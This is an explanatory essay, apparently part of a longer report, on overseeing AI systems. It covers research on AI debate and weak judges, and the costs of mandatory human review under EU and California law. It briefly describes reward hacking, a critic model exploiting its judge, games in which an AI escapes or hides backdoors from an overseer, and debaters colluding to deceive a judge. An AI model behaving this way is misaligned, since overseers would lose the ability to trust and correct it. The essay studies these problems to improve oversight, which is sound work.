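In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one statement and answered questions. Debate corrected many false beliefs but left people only a little more accurate than guessing, which would give 50%. Combining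 several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the final accuracy to 65.3%.

Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the others did not change significantly. If a safety plan uses weaker models as judges because people are too slow, debate may not help those models as it helped people.

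Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One model answered a coding or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker one judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds for people too, a reviewer too tired to check a critic's claims would gain little from a good critic.

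Debate may also help while a model is in training. Developers often reward a model according to another AI's verdicts, and the model can learn to win the judge's approval without being right, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the answer key gave 77.3%.

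The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing longer criticisms, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model exploited it sooner, though an extra round of rebuttal made up for this.

The judge can also check work piece by piece. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for checking intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a step often has a right answer, which open-ended work by agents often lacks. According to the survey, it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use.

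*FormalJudge* (2026) narrows the judge's job further. An AI model extracts facts from the record of what an agent did, and a conventional logic program checks whether those facts break a rule. For a rule against unapproved payments, the model might only have to find out whether the agent paid and whether anyone had approved the payment first. A small model that judges this way could detect deception by a much larger agent. The method cannot catch misconduct that no rule covers, and it depends on an accurate record.

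### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They had AI models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured general ability in Elo points, as in chess, taking the ratings from a public ranking of chatbots. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated the overseer's chances as follows:

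| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. All the success rates fall further when the overseen system is even stronger.

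These estimates already include the best use of a chain, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one again. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds 66% of the time. A chain is worthwhile when the smaller gaps make each step much more likely to succeed than a single large step would be. When the game favours the overseen system, a single step works best.

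The capability gap matters more in some kinds of oversight than in others. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not harder to judge. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should choose forms of oversight that give the overseer an advantage from the start. Their models were playing roles in simplified games, and all the overseers were AI systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people would fail at real oversight.

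Newer work shows a similar decline, with an exception. In the *FormalJudge* tests, ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents they judged grew larger. But in one of the pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles and the judge only 12.5%, yet a critic improved the judge's score by 14 points. Checking a proposed solution can be much easier than finding one, so oversight should keep working for longer where a good answer is easy to recognise than where the judge needs nearly as much skill as the system.

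A system can overwhelm its overseers with the volume of its work even if it is no better at the task than they are, as the longer waits for code review suggest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight work needs and how much it gets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before they miss a failure, so a clean record may only mean that nothing has gone wrong yet.

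### Whether AI monitors can take over

If people are too slow and tire too easily, AI could do the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its rate did not fall in long sessions. With the costs in the earlier example, blocking 89% would be worth $890 per action, before subtracting the cost of any good actions the check blocked.

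A person might still catch what the check misses. The testers refused six commands that the check had allowed, or 0.6% of the total. In the example, those six catches would be worth about $5.70 per action, less than the $10 the reviewer's own mistakes cost. So a reviewer worth $126 per action alone would not be worth adding behind the check unless they looked at only the riskiest actions. Six catches are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that people and the check tended to miss the same commands, since the testers refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked and only about 5% of those it allowed.

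The comparison comes from the company that sells the product, and the planted commands were obvious. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with harder synthetic cases. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use and still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to important systems.

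A more basic objection, which also applies to AI code review, is that a monitor may share the faults of the system it monitors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if both are accurate overall or if they share a developer or an underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

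A second monitor can lose most of its benefit if it misses the same disasters as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of disasters will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if the second misses everything the first does. In the example, that difference is worth $90 per action.

Carro and colleagues found that when AI judges discussed a debate in panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels that mixed models from different developers showed the opposite pattern, and discussion made the larger mixed panels more accurate. Using monitors from several developers should therefore help, though it can't remove the errors that all capable models share. It also wouldn't be enough if the systems cooperated against their overseers. Engels and colleagues warn that two debaters might work together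 to deceive the judge.

Jain and colleagues argue that people will keep one advantage by definition, because they are the authority on what they want. An AI may predict a user's wishes well, but an action is authorised only if the user would actually allow it. This suggests dividing the work so that people set the limits and AI systems enforce them.

However, people may set those limits badly. Among the first 94 participants in the study of user-written permission policies, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group, with a confidence interval from 10 to 40 points. The rule writers knew what they wanted, but they still had to foresee what an agent might try.

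## Rules that require human review, and their costs

Mandatory human review means that a law or an organisation requires a person to check an AI's output before anyone uses it. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have adopted several such rules, and some similar ones, for decisions that can deprive someone of a job, a loan or medical treatment. These rules all apply whether or not the reviewer is more accurate than the AI.

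### What the rules require

| Rule | When a person must act | What the person does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is running | Monitors it, and can override or stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14, biometric identification | Before anyone acts on a match | Confirms the match separately from a second person | December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | When the person affected requests it | Intervenes in an automated decision | 2018 |
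| California SB 1120 | Before a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | Makes the decision | 2025 |
| California SB 947 | Before an employer disciplines or fires someone mainly on an AI's output | Looks for evidence that supports the output | July 2027 |

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They don't have to approve each decision, and how closely they must watch depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

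Article 14 requires companies to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. But people who know about a bias may still show it, and the article doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice, which was far more common in the kidney trial. Overseers who learn to watch only for automation bias might reject even more good advice. They also need enough training and authority to question the system, as AI governance specialists stress in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

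The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in footage of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches get past both, but the pair also rejects nearly 10% of the true ones. That is a sensible trade when a false match could jail an innocent person. But both people look at the same pictures, so their mistakes will overlap and more false matches will get through.

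Police, border and asylum authorities can skip the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although they are the authorities most likely to detain someone. According to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system's operator may be one of the two people, and the check should not be an unnecessary burden.

Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, it will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

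Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A human therefore reviews the decision only on request, and the article does not describe what a proper review involves.

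An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee take part in every decision. European data protection authorities advise that a token role does not count, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop that change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on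 AI data use*, so the package is not yet law.

California's SB 1120 bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other qualified clinician must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 1120*, 2024). This rule gives the person the most to do, because checking the AI's answer is not enough. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible for a refusal.

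The ban lists denials, delays and changes but not approvals. An insurer might therefore let software approve requests and send only the rest to clinicians, although another sentence in the law reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician. If software may approve requests, the law protects patients from wrong denials without delaying the care they are due. Insurers must also periodically review the AI's performance and outcomes. The California Department of Insurance repeats this requirement in *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025).

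In September 2026 California adopted SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

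A reviewer who uses only the system's own data may mistake the same evidence for independent support. Suppose a system recommends firing a warehouse worker for a low productivity score, and a manager checks the figures behind the score. The figures will look low to the manager too, even if the worker spent the month training a new colleague. The manager could learn this by talking to the colleague, but the law lets the employer choose which evidence to use. A manager who treated the figures as separate confirmation of the score would be showing correlation neglect, as the radiologists did.

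The law does not define "primarily relies", according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can seek further damages. Earlier versions of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

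### When review is worth its price

Suppose an AI gets 98% of its decisions right. A reviewer costs $50 a case, catches 30% of the AI's errors and spoils 0.2% of its right answers. If a spoiled answer does as much harm as an error by the AI, then

gain per case = (0.02 × 0.30 − 0.98 × 0.002) × cost of an error − $50

The part in brackets is about 0.004, so review prevents roughly four errors in every 1,000 cases. If an error costs $10,000, review is worth about $40 a case, which is less than the reviewer's fee. At $100,000 an error, it is worth about $400, or eight times the fee. Review breaks even when an error costs about $12,400.

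The result depends heavily on how often reviewers spoil right answers, because nearly all the answers are right. If reviewers spoil 1% of them instead of 0.2%, they fix 60 errors in 10,000 cases and introduce 98. Review then does net harm even before counting what it costs, and higher stakes increase that harm. Review adds more errors than it fixes once reviewers spoil more than about 0.6% of right answers, or one in 160.

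A catch rate of 30% is plausible, since it lies between the two rates that Shi and colleagues measured on safety questions. The spoilage rate of 0.2% is probably too low, given how often clinicians in the Kenyan trial ignored sound advice. Few organisations know their reviewers' spoilage rate, and none of the rules above requires them to measure it.

The calculation improves if the reviewer sees only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI flags 10% of cases as doubtful, and these contain 60% of its errors. Each reviewed case is now worth about $340 at the lower stake, for the same $50. Over 10,000 cases, the two policies compare as follows:

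| | Review every case | Review the flagged 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 60 | 36 |
| Right answers spoiled | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of review | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Net gain if an error costs $10,000 | −$96,000 | $292,000 |
| Net gain if an error costs $100,000 | $3,540,000 | $3,374,000 |

At the higher stake, reviewing everything comes out slightly ahead, because the 9,000 unflagged cases still contain 80 errors and checking them is worth about $68 a case. Flagged cases may be harder for people as well as for the AI. But even if the reviewer caught only 10% of the errors among them, reviewing each one would be worth about $100 at the lower stake, twice the fee.

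Lawmakers have mostly required human review for whole categories of decisions, and with good reason. An insurer that could skip review whenever its AI was confident would have an incentive to build an AI that reports high confidence. But a company that reviews every decision in a category spends most of its review budget on cases the AI got right. Under such a rule, an organisation could still have reviewers look briefly at every case and spend most of their time on the doubtful ones.

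### Reviewers who only approve

A reviewer who approves everything costs $50 a case and changes nothing. False assurance can do more harm than the expense, because managers, regulators and the public may believe that somebody is checking the decisions. In the example, a manager who thinks reviewers catch 30% of errors expects about 160 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases, but there are 200 if the reviewers approve everything. Because of this mistaken belief, the manager may use the AI for riskier decisions or cancel other checks.

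An approval looks the same in the records whether or not the reviewer read the case. SB 947 requires employers to tell a fired worker that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the AI's output. It doesn't require them to say how long the review took or which evidence the person used, so a worker who doubts the review has little information to check it with.

A more accurate AI makes it harder for reviewers to stay attentive. A reviewer who handles ten cases a day sees an error about once a week if the AI is right 98% of the time, and about once every ten weeks if it is right 99.8% of the time. Reviewers who rarely find errors have less reason to look for them, and they trust the system more with each case it gets right. The employer may also give each reviewer more cases because the AI has a good record.

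### How a small backlog becomes a long wait

Requiring review of every case also ties the speed of the whole process to the number of reviewers. If cases arrive at random, review times vary at random and one queue feeds one reviewer, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (reviews per day − arrivals per day)

A reviewer who can handle ten cases a day gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system | Share of cases taking over five days |
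|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | almost none |
| 9 | 1 day | 0.7% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 8% |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 61% |

Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds 19% to the work and makes the wait four times as long. The reviewer works at the same speed but has fewer idle hours to catch up after a busy morning. At ten or more arrivals a day, the queue keeps growing. This helps explain why code review slowed down so much when AI agents began writing more code.

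If each day of delay costs $20, waiting also adds $10 to each case when 8 requests arrive a day and $40 when 9.5 do, nearly as much as the review itself. In health care, SB 1120 limits the wait to five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, once insurers have the information they need. An insurer whose reviewer received 9.5 requests a day would miss the five-day limit in about one of every 12 cases.

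Managers can shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers, but reviewers can also shorten it by reading less. A reviewer who completes ten reviews in an eight-hour day spends 48 minutes on each. If 9.5 cases arrive per day, cutting that to 42 minutes reduces the average wait from two days to half a day. An organisation that measures only waiting times will see this improvement but not what the reviewer missed by spending six fewer minutes on each case. Strict deadlines and mandatory review therefore conflict unless the organisation pays for enough reviewers.

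### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such oversight rules can do more harm than good in government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some, like Article 22, restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, or require officials to be meaningfully involved.

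All of these policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms well, and Green's first objection is that the evidence suggests they cannot. People follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. Telling officials that they have discretion, or that their role must be meaningful, does not enable them to oversee algorithms well.

His second objection is that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it gives agencies a reason to adopt algorithms they should have rejected. Suppose a welfare office wants software that predicts fraud, and critics show that it often flags innocent people. The office can reply that an official makes the final decision. When the official approves a false accusation, the office and the software company can blame the official instead of taking responsibility for the software.

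Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their planned human oversight has worked in tests. The public would then review and approve that case. Emanuel and his co-authors in JAMA start from similar evidence about people's failures but would remove the doctor, whereas Green would often remove the algorithm. They differ largely because Emanuel expects an AI that is more accurate than doctors, while Green is concerned with tools that may be inaccurate or unjust however well an official uses them.

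### What defenders of review say

The usual defence of these rules is that they make someone accountable. In California, a patient whose insurer refuses an operation can find out which clinician was responsible, and that clinician could lose their licence. This is better than a refusal that nobody admits to making. But holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. If they did not, Green's objection applies, and it would be better to hold the insurer responsible for the error rate of the whole process.

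People also need someone to appeal to. A borrower may know that a missed payment on their record was the bank's own mistake, and a person can listen and correct it. This is a strong argument for human review after a complaint, because the borrower brings evidence the AI did not have. It is a much weaker argument for having a person check every decision before the borrower hears about it.

Some defenders of human review say that a machine should not make the final decision about a person. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, links Article 22 to human dignity and explains it as protection against becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. In a California Senate press release, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's federation of labour unions, similarly said that SB 947 would protect the dignity of work. This argument does not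 depend on how accurate the machine is, but it applies only when reviewers actually consider the person's case. A worker fired by a manager who just clicks "approve" is treated with no more respect than one fired by software, and might reasonably prefer a fair machine to a careless manager.

The last argument is that the evidence of AI's superiority comes mostly from tests, not from real decisions about the people these laws protect. An AI that scores 98% on a supplier's test may do worse on unusual applicants or incomplete records. For many of these decisions, nobody can say what 98% accuracy would mean. There is no known correct answer to check a firing against, because an employer never learns how a dismissed worker would have performed. Without knowing which decisions are right, nobody can calculate whether human overrides do harm.

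This argument also cannot show that review helps. If an AI is unproven, so is the reviewer's ability to correct it, and Green would ask why the agency is using it at all. The argument better supports keeping people in charge while an organisation gathers evidence. As part of that, reviewers could decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer, which would show how often each is right when they disagree.

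### Other ways to check

An organisation could let the AI decide and have people check a random sample of its decisions afterwards. Unlike a review of flagged cases, this can include cases where the AI is confident and wrong. If the AI's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the number of errors in a sample of 1,000 would rise from about 20 to about 40, a difference too large to put down to chance. A sample of 100 is too small to show this reliably, because it would contain four or more errors about one time in seven even if the error rate were still 2%.

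Sampling does not help people whose cases are not in the sample, and its accuracy depends on the checkers. If they recognise only 30% of errors, they will find about six of the 20 and report an error rate of 0.6%. Experts who spend several hours on each sampled case would find more, and a small sample makes that practical.

Under review on appeal, people check only decisions that someone already suspects are wrong. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, half of the errors harm the person concerned, and a fifth of those people appeal. If another 180 people appeal correct decisions, reviewing all 200 appeals costs $10,000. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they fix 20 errors at $500 each. By comparison, reviewing every case costs about $12,400 per error prevented.

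However, 180 errors remain. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour, and many people don't know that they can appeal or lack the time. Those with the least money and education may be the least likely to complain, so a system that relies on appeals could correct errors mostly for people who are better off. Appeals also come after the decision, which is too late for a patient who needed treatment sooner. Giving everyone a clear reason for the decision and continuing their benefits during an appeal would reduce these problems but not remove them.

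Monitoring outcomes avoids the question of whether people or AI judge better. If patients recover, borrowers repay and appeals rarely succeed, the decision process is probably working. SB 1120 already combines outcome monitoring with human review. But outcomes may take years to appear, and some may never be observed. An insurer that refuses an operation does not see what the operation would have achieved. Small effects also take a very large number of cases to detect, as the Kenyan trial showed. With rare disasters, the first bad outcome may be the one that the monitoring was supposed to prevent.

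Journals face a milder version of the same choice. King and Worthington propose that editors call in human reviewers only when needed. How well this works depends on how well editors can judge when the AI may be wrong.

### Licensing AI that works alone

A government could also license an AI system to work without case-by-case review, as it licenses doctors. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel discussed this for medicine in JAMA in May 2026. Licensing requires a standard that a system must meet before it may treat patients alone, and rules about which patients it may treat. It does not require Emanuel and Wachter to settle their disagreement, published three months later, over whether doctors with AI will provide the best care. According to Axios, a US Food and Drug Administration discussion paper raises the similar idea of assessing devices that use generative AI much as people assess doctors.

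The advantage of licensing over mandatory review is that one thorough examination of the system replaces brief daily checks by thousands of tired reviewers. The licence could be narrow at first, covering prescription renewals for stable patients, for example, and the regulator could widen it as results came in. The regulator could also require sample checks and outcome monitoring, which would make up for some of the weaknesses of testing beforehand.

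But licensing doctors relies on facts about people that don't hold for software. A doctor who passes the exams will know much the same things a month later, while a company can replace a model overnight. Retesting every version will slow down improvements, but without retesting, the licence may cover a model that is no longer in use. Exams also assume that someone who answers the questions well can handle similar problems that the exam leaves out, which is still in dispute for medical AI.

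A faulty model could also harm more patients than a bad doctor, because it can make the same mistake in every clinic on the same day. Suspending its licence would stop the harm but would cut off care for all its patients at once, and clinics that had dismissed their doctors would have nobody to take over.

According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. A licence for AI to practise alone would probably need an exception there. Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays when a licensed system hurts someone. Axios reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed, even as Utah prepares for AI that provides care on its own. Under mandatory review, the doctor who approved the AI's decision is the obvious person to sue. Without a reviewing doctor,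 a patient would need a claim against the clinic or the company that built the system.
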